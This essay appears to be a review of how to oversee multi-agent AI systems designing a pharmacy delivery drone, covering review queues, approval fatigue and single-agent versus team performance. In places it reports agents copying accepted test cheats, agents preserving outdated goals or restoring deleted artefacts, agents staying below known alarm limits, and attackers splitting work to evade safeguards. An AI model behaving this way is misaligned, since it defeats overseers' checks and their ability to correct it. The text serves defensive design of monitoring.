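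The results also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody yet knows how often a first cheat would arise in a real design project, or whether components would copy a flattering noise estimate as readily as they copy a cheat in code.

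For the drone, one precaution is to mark a layout "accepted" only after it passes tests that the generator can't see, as Vaid recommends for code. When the cheat carried no label, a chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule brought cheating down to 20%. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated despite the same message. A critic that finds a fault in a latch should therefore be able to delay the latch's entry into the library, because a note added later may do little.

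### General intelligence from a patchwork

The discussion so far has assumed that one firm chooses all the components and knows what they are. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers what might happen when agents from many firms hand work to each other. It suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which can do all those tasks alone.

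In their example, agent A produces a financial report by asking agent B to find company filings, C to extract the figures and D to write code that analyses the trends, and then combining the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. If enough agents can find and hire each other, the network might come to handle nearly any task. This could happen gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, and it might not need a central orchestrator at all.

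Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's services as a precedent, but they take the possibility of collective agency more seriously than he does. They point out that groups such as corporations can have beliefs and motives that differ from those of their members. A patchwork could also include people, and a network that sets the objectives and hires human experts for narrow tasks still counts as one in a weaker sense. That would reverse Drexler's arrangement, in which people set the objectives and AI systems do the narrow tasks.

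The patchwork is a hypothesis, and the financial report shows only that a group can have an *ability* its members lack. It is not evidence that the group has acquired a goal. Tomašev and colleagues even suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single system, because overseers can regulate the exchanges between agents instead of trying to align an opaque internal process. It is difficult, however, to choose how densely to connect the agents. According to *Institutional AI*, dense connections speed up both coordination and the spread of problems, while sparse ones limit that spread but also make problems harder to correct. A pharmacy whose purchasing service communicates with a supplier's agent has joined such a network, and may want to route all outside requests through one gateway that it can monitor and close.

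### Signs that the whole is acting as an agent

*Plans nobody requested.* Every task in the project log should trace back to the specification or to a change that someone approved. A builder can have software list the tasks that don't. Many will be harmless retries. A set of small tasks that make sense only together would be more worrying. For example, the log might show a supplier's price list for large motors, a draft letter to the aviation regulator and a booking at a bigger test field, when nobody has asked for a bigger drone. The check has to cover the whole log because each task may look harmless on its own. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past an AI company's safeguards by splitting its work in this way.

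When the pharmacy approves the drone, the project's accounts, running programs and spending permissions should close. One test is to end a job and count what is still active an hour later, including work that components have passed to outside services. Tomašev and colleagues say a shutdown must be able to reach all of this delegated work. They would also watch for groups of agents that settle into stable, tightly connected clusters, and for sudden jumps in what the agents can do together, especially if the agents are accumulating resources at the same time. Anything that reappears after a clean-up, as the OpenAI agents' message board did, deserves more attention than something that nobody remembered to delete.

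*Resistance to changed goals.* Halfway through a trial project, the builder can change the specification from long range to low noise and start a second copy of the system with the new specification and an empty record. Some delay in the first copy is reasonable, because it has half-finished work to drop. If it still proposes long-range drones well after the second copy has begun proposing quiet ones, the builder can clear the library, the plan and the components' saved files one at a time to find which one preserves the old goal. An outdated plan is easy to replace, but it is much more serious if components hide the change from each other or restore the old plan after someone has deleted it. The builder should run this trial unannounced and keep the alarm thresholds secret, since Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any limit they know about.

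## Where people decide, and when they become the bottleneck

After the frosty test flight, the drone project stopped until an engineer picked one of three revised plans. People could step in like this at hundreds of points in a design project, so the builder has to decide which ones are worth the wait.

### Three human roles

Section 24 of Drexler's 2019 report distinguishes three ways for people to take part in technical development. In *participation*, they act inside the working loop, which may have to wait for them. In *guidance*, they set objectives and judge results. In *monitoring*, they watch things such as information flows, spending and the abilities of new components, so they can intervene if something looks dangerous.

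| Role | Example from the drone project | Does the work wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | An engineer checks each motor arm before the next simulation | Yes |
| Guidance | The pharmacy chooses quiet over range and judges the best layouts | Only if the next step depends on the answer |
| Monitoring | An engineer watches the budget and the log of tasks | No, unless the engineer stops it |

Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor the loop from outside without slowing it down, and that their participation is optional. But that argument covers only basic AI research, not applications such as delivery drones.

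The case for design rests instead on his point, in section 26, that finding out what people want is part of designing. Suppose that, during an hour spent discussing a mock-up, the pharmacy's staff realise that customers with dogs would rather have the parcel lowered on a line than have the drone land. No simulation could have supplied that requirement. This is a good argument for the time people spend choosing between things they value, but not for the time an engineer spends looking for a wrong unit in a battery calculation, which reveals nothing about what anyone wants.

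Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers did much of this oversight before an agent started work. They listed things it must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones, all of which is guidance in Drexler's terms. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because small tasks finished quickly. If so, a drone project with jobs that run overnight would probably need more monitoring.

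The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, which counts as participation whenever the next step has to wait for the review. They found reviewing slow because they hadn't written the code themselves. An agent that fixed one fault might also change something else, so they had to review everything again. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and other firms may work differently.

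### Slow choices and fast ones

In section 27, Drexler expects competition to push people out of decisions that need a very fast response, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He expects people to keep making strategic decisions, because an AI system that can make an excellent choice can also offer them several excellent options. If time is short, a person can glance down the list and choose by gut feeling.

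A plan that people choose slowly can also include fast responses. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but provides for very rapid counterstrikes. The pharmacy might take a week to decide how strong a wind should make the drone turn back. The flight software can then apply that decision in a fraction of a second.

Developers seem to want a similar division. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 860 Microsoft developers about where they did and didn't want AI help. Of the 223 who gave substantive answers on design and planning, many wanted a system that would compare alternatives, find hidden dependencies or turn an approved plan into a list of tasks. But they didn't want it to own the plan or settle the final design. One wrote that "the end decision and plan should be my responsibility".

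Developers took this position even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle, so better models alone may not change their minds. That fits Drexler's expectation, but it is weak evidence about what firms will do. Choudhuri and colleagues link the refusal partly to professional identity, which an employer under pressure from a rival may not share. The answers also date from July 2025 and describe preferences, not behaviour.

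Several hundred decisions fall between the strategic choices and the split-second ones. They aren't urgent, but they would take weeks if each one waited for a person. Drexler suggests using models of human approval to pick out the few that deserve attention. The system would request advice when the models predict that people would be concerned about a decision but can't reliably predict whether they would approve.

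Hardly anyone would care about the colour of a cable hidden inside the frame, so the system can choose it. People would care a lot about a latch with no lock, but they would obviously reject it, so the system can drop that option without asking. People would also care about lowering a parcel over a public pavement, but their answer is hard to predict, so the system should ask an engineer.

The danger is that the model will wrongly classify a decision as one nobody will care about, so no person will see it. How much attention a filter saves also depends on the system whose output it filters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other only 29.6%. Presumably the second gave better signals of when it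 was wrong. A firm choosing between two generators should therefore measure how much review each one needs as well as its accuracy.

### A limit on speed

Suppose the drone project takes 1,000 hours, and 50 of them are human decisions that everything else waits for. If AI does the other 950 hours of work *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1,000 / (50 + 950/s)

Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. However fast the AI becomes, the factor can't exceed 1,000/50, or 20.

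| Speed of the AI work | Length of the project | Overall speed-up | Share of the time spent on human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 145 hours | 6.9 times | 34% |
| 100 times faster | 59.5 hours | 16.8 times | 84% |
| Instant | 50 hours | 20 times | 100% |

Reducing the time people spend on decisions matters more as the AI gets faster. With AI ten times faster, cutting human decision time from 50 hours to 25 raises the overall speed-up from 6.9 to 8.3. With AI 100 times faster, the same cut raises it from 16.8 to 29. A firm with little reason to speed up its reviewers' decisions today may therefore have a strong reason to do so after the next AI upgrade.

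A decision counts towards the 50 hours only if all the other work has to wait for it. If the generator can explore both landing and lowering while the pharmacy decides, the work takes more computing but isn't delayed. A builder can often rearrange the work this way, though the system then has to discard whatever the pharmacy rejects.

### The review queue

The 50 hours also assume that somebody is free as soon as a question arises. In practice, proposals wait in a queue. The simplest model has one reviewer, proposals that arrive at random, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. If the reviewer can handle μ proposals a day and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is

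1 / (μ − λ) days

Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue. For a reviewer who can handle 24 proposals in an eight-hour day, or one every 20 minutes, it gives:

| Proposals arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 12 | 40 minutes |
| 22 | Half a day |
| 23.5 | Two days |
| 24 or more | Grows without limit |

Going from 22 proposals a day to 23.5 adds less than 7% to the work but makes the average wait four times as long. Time the reviewer spends idle on a quiet morning can't be used on a busy afternoon, so a nearly full schedule leaves little time to catch up. At 24 a day, random variation in arrivals and review times makes the queue grow, though the reviewer could keep up if proposals arrived at regular intervals and each took 20 minutes.

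Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general model, in which review times can vary by any amount. The average wait before a review starts is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

where ρ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. The exponential case has c² = 1. If a few reviews turn into long repairs and c² rises to 3, the average time to a decision at 22 proposals a day goes from half a day to nearly a whole day, even if the average review still takes 20 minutes.

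AI help can make a team's work less predictable. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour on average without AI. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking each draft, but 15% of drafts contain errors that get past the check and need long repairs later. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only when the team is busier. At nine tasks every ten hours, the average wait is about five hours without AI and three with it. These numbers are illustrative, so a firm would have to log its own review and repair times to find out whether AI would shorten its waits.

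The same model predicts that overloaded reviewers will check less. Let π be the chance that a draft contains an error, K the loss if the error escapes, κ the rate at which reviewing reduces that risk, and θ the cost of holding up the queue for one more hour. The first moments of review save κKπ per hour and cost θ, so a reviewer should look at a draft only if

π > θ / (κK)

A longer queue raises θ and therefore the threshold. In one of the paper's worked cases, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. In this model, even a diligent, sensible reviewer would let more of the drone's layouts through unread in the week before a prototype deadline, when there are more of them and they are more rushed.

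Some reviewers' answers also come too late. If the pharmacy can cancel a motor order within one day and the review queue takes two, the reviewer can't stop the purchase. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time in which an action can still be undone. If no reviewer can respond in time, the system must treat the action as refused. This is safe for a motor order, but a project with a long queue could have many of its actions refused.

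### What reviewers catch

Software firms have already run into this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

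The study found no sudden drop in quality, judging by later fixes and reversed changes. This is the best evidence here that a firm can cut human review without immediate harm. It is weaker evidence about drones, because a bad latch is harder to recall than bad code, and slow deterioration would be easy to miss. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same authors in the same month, after adjusting for size.

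Public projects on GitHub show a different pattern. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that changes written by agents were accepted faster than those written by people, and that people reviewed a smaller share of the agents' changes, though that share was rising. The study doesn't establish a cause, but part of the speed may come from skipping review.

People seem to review poorly when they must approve every small step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, who had to approve each command and stopped paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention.

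Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding job and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have blocked only six more.

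The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't damage their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Engineers who have to fly the drone themselves would probably be more careful, but they would have to be several times better than these testers for step-by-step approval to offer much protection.

People seem to move from participating towards monitoring as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each action but interrupted it more often. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, reports that about 20% of new users' sessions in the study ran with fully automatic approval, rising to over 40% as users gained experience.

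People also tend to trust automated advice too much, which researchers call *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. So if the drone's reviewer can approve a layout with one click but must explain a rejection in writing, they will tend to approve it.

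Clearer displays may not solve this. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another study, in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. It would probably help to ask the drone's reviewer a specific question, such as how long the drone will hover if the battery has lost a fifth of its capacity.

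The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also took shortcuts. They assumed that an agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked fine. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary when there is more work than anyone can read. That may be true, but an aerodynamics expert who approves the drone's battery software this way hasn't really checked it.

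### Ways to ease the load

The simplest remedy is to review at milestones, for example when the specification is complete, when the pharmacy chooses a layout and before anyone orders parts. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to dislike, but people also seem to engage more with a decision when it is large enough to have an opinion about. But mistakes can spread between milestones. If a wrong battery figure enters the project the day after a review, the frame, the wiring and the noise estimate may all depend on it by the next review.

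Sampling cuts the load further but lets most individual mistakes through. If 4 of 200 wiring decisions are wrong and an engineer checks 20 at random, the chance of catching any of the four is about 35%. Sampling is better for measuring how often a component makes errors. If a component has an error rate of q, the chance that n independent checks all find no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends that firms complete this many checks in a row without finding an error before they stop reviewing a kind of task. That means about 150 checks for an acceptable error rate of 2%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The count should start again whenever the component changes.

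AI screening did far better than people in Anthropic's test, and it doesn't get tired. But it can miss the same errors as the component it screens, especially if both use the same model. Its successes may also make the people who provide a further check less careful. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, expect people to oversee AI designs less closely as errors become rarer, which makes each remaining error less likely to be noticed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

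With standing rules, people decide once for a whole class of cases, as the engineer did by approving RocketAgent's change of fuel mixture in advance. The drone's engineers might allow any motor change that adds less than 50 grams and doesn't increase the noise. Under such a rule, nobody judges the cases its author didn't foresee, such as a light, quiet motor from a supplier that is about to close. Rules also tend to become too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules would have permitted almost anything.

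A system can also bring people fewer, better options. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents send their human supervisors a request for advice when they face a difficult trade-off, and a package of evidence when they think the work is finished. The pharmacy might then get three layouts with test results instead of 18 with a paragraph each. This proposal has not been tested as a system. Whatever picks the three layouts also gains influence over the result, since the pharmacy can't choose a layout it never sees. Scoring advice as if the client had accepted it removes the reward for a persuasive description, but somebody should still look through the rejected layouts occasionally.

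If none of this is enough, the firm can hire a second reviewer. In the queue above, at 23.5 proposals a day, this would cut the average time to a decision from two days to about 26 minutes. Each reviewer would be idle about half the time, which keeps the wait short but may look wasteful to a manager. The firm can also limit the intake. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes admitting only as much work as the reviewers have time for. The firm then has to choose openly which excess work will wait, instead of letting every review become a little shallower.

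Whichever remedies a firm uses, it needs to know whether its reviewers are catching errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load, and also planting known errors among the proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. For the drone, a colleague could add a layout with an undersized motor arm once a week and check whether the reviewer approves it.

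### Whether checking is control

All these remedies assume that firms will want to keep people involved, but Ngo argued in *Comments on CAIS* that firms will face strong pressure not to. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on how other systems carry it out, the company has no reason to keep that executive.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed about decisions that need a quick response but not about strategic ones. He weakly expected people to stay in the loop for nearly all important decisions, at least until AI had helped to solve problems such as cancer and climate change. He compared this to using Google Maps, whose directions he almost always followed after checking that the route didn't use a closed road. Companies run by AI might in theory outcompete those that kept people in the loop, but Shah thought the difference would be small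 because the AI adviser would do most of the thinking. The human would only have to check that the result made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services.

Ngo replied that this kind of checking doesn't put humans in the loop, because the AI would act on its own while a human stood ready to stop it. He compared the AI to a chief executive and the humans to the board. Shah answered that people have a good deal of control over chief executives, compared with what they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal. Ngo was less reassured, since he regards chief executives as about the most single-minded maximisers among humans. Shah accepted that an AI in that job would be risky, but thought it would still be very different from a machine that maximises only one thing.

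Each of them is right about speed for a different kind of product. With AI 100 times faster, the drone project takes 59.5 hours with its human decisions and 9.5 hours without them, so a rival that dropped them would be six times as fast. But if waiting for parts and flying prototypes takes another 300 hours, which the AI can't shorten, the totals become 359.5 and 309.5 hours, and keeping people adds only 16%. Software has no such wait, and the pressure Ngo described is already visible there. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) notes that OpenAI and StrongDM have set up systems that develop software with little or no human involvement.

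Shah's example of control works because a driver can see a closed road without checking the map. An engineer can check a layout independently with a test flight or a separate simulation, but not with only the AI system's own explanation. Control also depends on what the engineer can do after finding a fault. An engineer who can choose among three tested layouts, or change a requirement and send all three back, is still directing the design, while one who can only reject the sole layout the day before a deadline has little more than Ngo's stop button. Claude Code users seem to have had little real control over individual commands and rather more over plans.

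### Who answers for the design

The law can reduce the pressure to remove people from the process, because a firm gains less from skipping a review if its rivals can't skip it either. Product-safety law places the main duty on the manufacturer, even if an AI system designs the whole drone. Göpfert and colleagues explain that manufacturers must have internal processes for product safety and make sure their products comply with the rules, while public authorities monitor the market.

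Göpfert and colleagues argue that the people responsible must understand a design well enough to judge its safety, and that tests must back up their understanding. They also want to prevent the system that generates designs from approving its own work or changing the requirements. A firm that follows these principles may have to turn down a drone that flies very well if none of its engineers can explain why it does.

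Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, by people who can understand a system's limits and notice when something is wrong. A tool for designing drones may not count as high-risk, so the builder needs legal advice. Where the article applies, *SARC* takes "effective" to mean that somebody is available when a question arrives. On that reading, the length of the queue matters legally as well as practically.

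Article 14 can't sensibly mean that a person must approve every action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this is impossible for an agent that plans and acts over a long task. A person supervising such an agent from a distance needs a record of what it did, and may discover harm to an individual only after it has happened. For the drone, this favours having a person approve anything irreversible in advance, such as a large order or a flight over houses, and keeping a complete log of the smaller steps.

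Some fields also require a professional's signature. In many places, a licensed engineer has to sign a building's structural drawings and can lose their licence for signing carelessly, which gives them a personal reason to resist a hurried approval. But signing takes seconds while a proper review may take days, so a firm that wants the drawings properly reviewed before they are signed has to pay for the engineer's time.

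## Whether a single agent does better

If a pharmacy pays for separate components, hidden tests and careful review, a rival might still get a better drone for less money by giving the whole job to one AI agent.

### Why agents might win

In 2016, Gwern gave an economic reason to expect this. People want results, not advice on how to get them, and as software improves, the person involved becomes the slowest and least reliable step. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. But chess has an agreed definition of winning, while a pharmacy still has to decide how much noise its customers will put up with,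 and a stronger search program can't settle that.

Gwern thinks a more important reason is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. A system can choose which part of its input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering questions. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

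Suppose the drone's tester has to find, to within 10 g, the lightest battery that gives 25 minutes of hovering, and the answer lies between 1 and 2 kg. Working through a fixed list of weights in 10 g steps could take about 100 simulations. If the tester instead uses each result to pick the next weight, it can halve the range every time and finish in seven. Gwern cites a similar result from machine learning, where letting the learner choose its training examples cuts the number needed for an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

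This is a real advantage, but the halving procedure is a few lines of code and has no goal beyond the battery. AlphaGo, which Gwern gives as an example, likewise had no objective beyond the game it was playing. Google DeepMind first trained it to predict human moves, then brought it to a superhuman level through games against itself. So the argument shows that feedback and choice are valuable, which Drexler has no reason to deny, but not that a system needs open-ended goals to have them.

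Ngo's objections support a different version of the competitive argument. If end-to-end training beats hand-designed stages, and most tasks draw on the same mental abilities, then one broad system should outperform many narrow ones, regardless of their goals. By 2023, developers were using foundation models, each trained once on broad data, for translation, coding and most other tasks. Critics argued that this had invalidated Drexler's picture of a separate model for each task.

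### The replies

In Section 12 of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value. He reasons that people value an AI system for what it does, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that a full range of services would already do these things. This argument is persuasive if the services would perform as well as the agent, which critics doubt.

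Rohin Shah replied to Gwern, roughly, that Drexler's services aren't tools in Gwern's sense. They can act without waiting for a person's approval, and developers can train them by reinforcement learning. They can therefore have most of the advantages on Gwern's list and still have bounded tasks.

In 2023, Drexler conceded that language models were very different from the technology he had expected. He thought his abstract account of how people would organise AI work still fitted well, with one large model now able to fill many roles. These models got most of their knowledge from predicting existing text, which requires no goals, and this supports his case. This support has weakened since 2023 because developers now do much more training on long tasks with tools.

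Together, these replies answer the claim that good design needs a goal-pursuing agent fairly well. They answer Ngo less well, because one bounded system that does the whole job in a single context could still outperform a set of bounded services. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

In the most systematic comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations overall. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, the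 agents debate as equals. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
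| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning how to craft objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the 70% fall in Minecraft means the success rate dropped from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but the results varied widely around it.

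The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could read company filings while another looked at regulation and a third at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, arranging the materials and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used tokens that could have gone to planning.

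In a drone project, collecting battery prices, aviation rules and rivals' specifications resembles the financial task, while adjusting the battery and frame to each other is closer to the crafting task, because each step depends on the last. But these experiments averaged only 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. A firm with a $50,000 design project could pay for many more messages between its components, so the losses on long sequences may be smaller in practice.

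Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, and they don't count wrong answers. On average, independent teams failed 63% of their tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. A central check seems to help, but the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 doesn't mean it would prevent three quarters of the mistakes in a design.

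In the best-known result, a statistical model that the researchers fitted to their data predicts that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. A stronger agent leaves less for a team to improve, while coordination still uses part of the budget. On the two programming benchmarks, this threshold correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 cases.

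The threshold is only a rough guide. The term that produces it in the statistical model is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from just six benchmarks. Office tasks are also an exception, because decentralised teams gained a little on them even though the single agent's success rate was well above 45%. If the threshold does hold, divided systems will have an advantage on fewer tasks as models improve. The strongest models in the study were of the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their successors will exceed 45% on many more tasks.

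### What a handover loses

A single agent has its whole history available. A component in a divided system usually gets only a summary of what the previous component did, and the summary may leave out something the next one needs. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off with information theory.

Let M be everything in the first component's context, and m the message it sends. The next component has its own instructions, X, and has to work out some result, Y. The information that the message loses is

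Δ = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)

where I(M; Y | X) measures how much M reveals about Y to someone who already knows X. The loss can't be negative, because the message contains nothing that wasn't in M. It is zero if the message includes everything the next component needs.

Summarising also has a benefit, because it removes clutter that might confuse the next component. Yu and colleagues write the net gain from a handover as

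G = H(M | m) − βΔ

where H(M | m) is the amount of information that the summary removes and β is the weight given to losing something useful. They argue that β is larger for more capable models, which can cope with the clutter and make better use of the details.

Suppose the frame component's record contains 1,000 bits and the component sends a 100-bit summary. The summary omits 900 bits, 50 of which would have been useful, so the gain is 900 − 50β. This summary gains 400 with a weak model whose β is 10 but loses 600 with a strong model whose β is 30. Nobody can measure β directly, so the formula is better for understanding the trade-off than for calculating it.

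The researchers tested the idea on three language models by giving a single agent and a team the same sequence of subtasks. The single agent kept its full history from one subtask to the next, while each team member got only a summary from the previous member. The table shows how many percentage points the team gained or lost.

| Task | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
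|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a simulated home | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Online shopping | Details of the products seen so far | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office tasks | Exact names, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans with strict constraints | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

When the next worker needed only one fact, the team did better than a single agent with all three models, though the strongest gained little. When a travel plan had to be consistent throughout, the team helped the two weaker models and badly hurt the strongest. This agrees with the Google and MIT finding that teams help less as single agents improve. However, all three models are small by current standards and each comes from a different generation, so the trend may not continue smoothly up to today's best systems.

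In a further test, the researchers gave a single agent the team's list of subtasks, which lowered its success rate on the household chores by between 6 and 19 points. The teams had benefited on those chores from giving each worker a clean context, rather than from dividing the work. A builder can also give a single agent a clean context by clearing out old logs.

MAKER's million error-free moves also fit the theory, because each call needed only the disk positions and the last move. The drone's latch is similar if the frame component needs only the load on its mountings. The choice between a winged drone and a quadcopter is more like the travel plan. When a builder can't tell in advance which details will matter, it is safer to let the next component search the full project record or query the previous component than to rely on one summary.

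### A test with customers

A drone design system also has to talk to its client, but none of the benchmarks in the Google and MIT study included a user. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a single agent with a team on customer-service jobs for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. A language model played the customer in all roughly 7,950 conversations.

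The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the researchers' basic validity checks, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one. It lost by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where it should have won according to the 45% threshold. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens. The team didn't make measurably fewer wrongful changes to the database, even though its policy adviser should have been its main advantage.

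Yang and Shi disclose that the team had a serious handicap because its orchestrator was never given the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used. About three quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. The researchers built a corrected version but didn't run it on the full set of tasks. The results also depended on the simulated customer. In the case that ended in a tie, switching to a different simulator gave the team a 10-point advantage.

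The study is therefore weak evidence against dividing work in general, but good evidence that a conversation component will promise the pharmacy things the drone generator can't deliver if it doesn't know what the generator can accept. Anyone who separates the two should give the conversation component an accurate description of the generator's inputs and limits, and check that the generator receives the orders as written.

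All of these studies compare one tool-using agent with several, and none compares goal-pursuing agents with non-agentic services. They provide evidence about whether dividing the work makes a system perform worse, but not about whether good design needs an agent with its own goals.

### Engineering software

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests AI agents on 1,301 tasks in 26 professional engineering programs, covering mechanical parts, buildings, circuits, simulation, manufacturing and 3D graphics. Ordinary software reopens the agent's files and checks their geometry, physical properties and compliance with design rules. On most tasks, the agent gets credit only if it meets every criterion.

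The researchers ran seven models on 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are already a poor guide to what AI can do, though the pattern of failures will probably last longer.

Tasks that passed a design through several programs were by far the hardest. Only 6 of 168 runs (3.6%) succeeded, and the agents scored just 11% of what they scored on single-program tasks in the same software. One agent did the whole job in every run, so the handovers were between programs, not between agents. A system that divided the work would have the same handovers and probably more.

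In the most useful part of the study, the researchers set four engineering targets in two versions. One version prescribed the programs, the order of the stages and the files to pass between them, and all 28 runs failed. The other gave the agent an empty computer and let it choose its own software and methods, and 13 of 28 runs succeeded. This supports Ngo's suspicion that people are poor at choosing structure for AI systems. But the sample is small, and the comparison favours the free version because the software checked only its final design, while runs of the prescribed version could also fail on an intermediate file.

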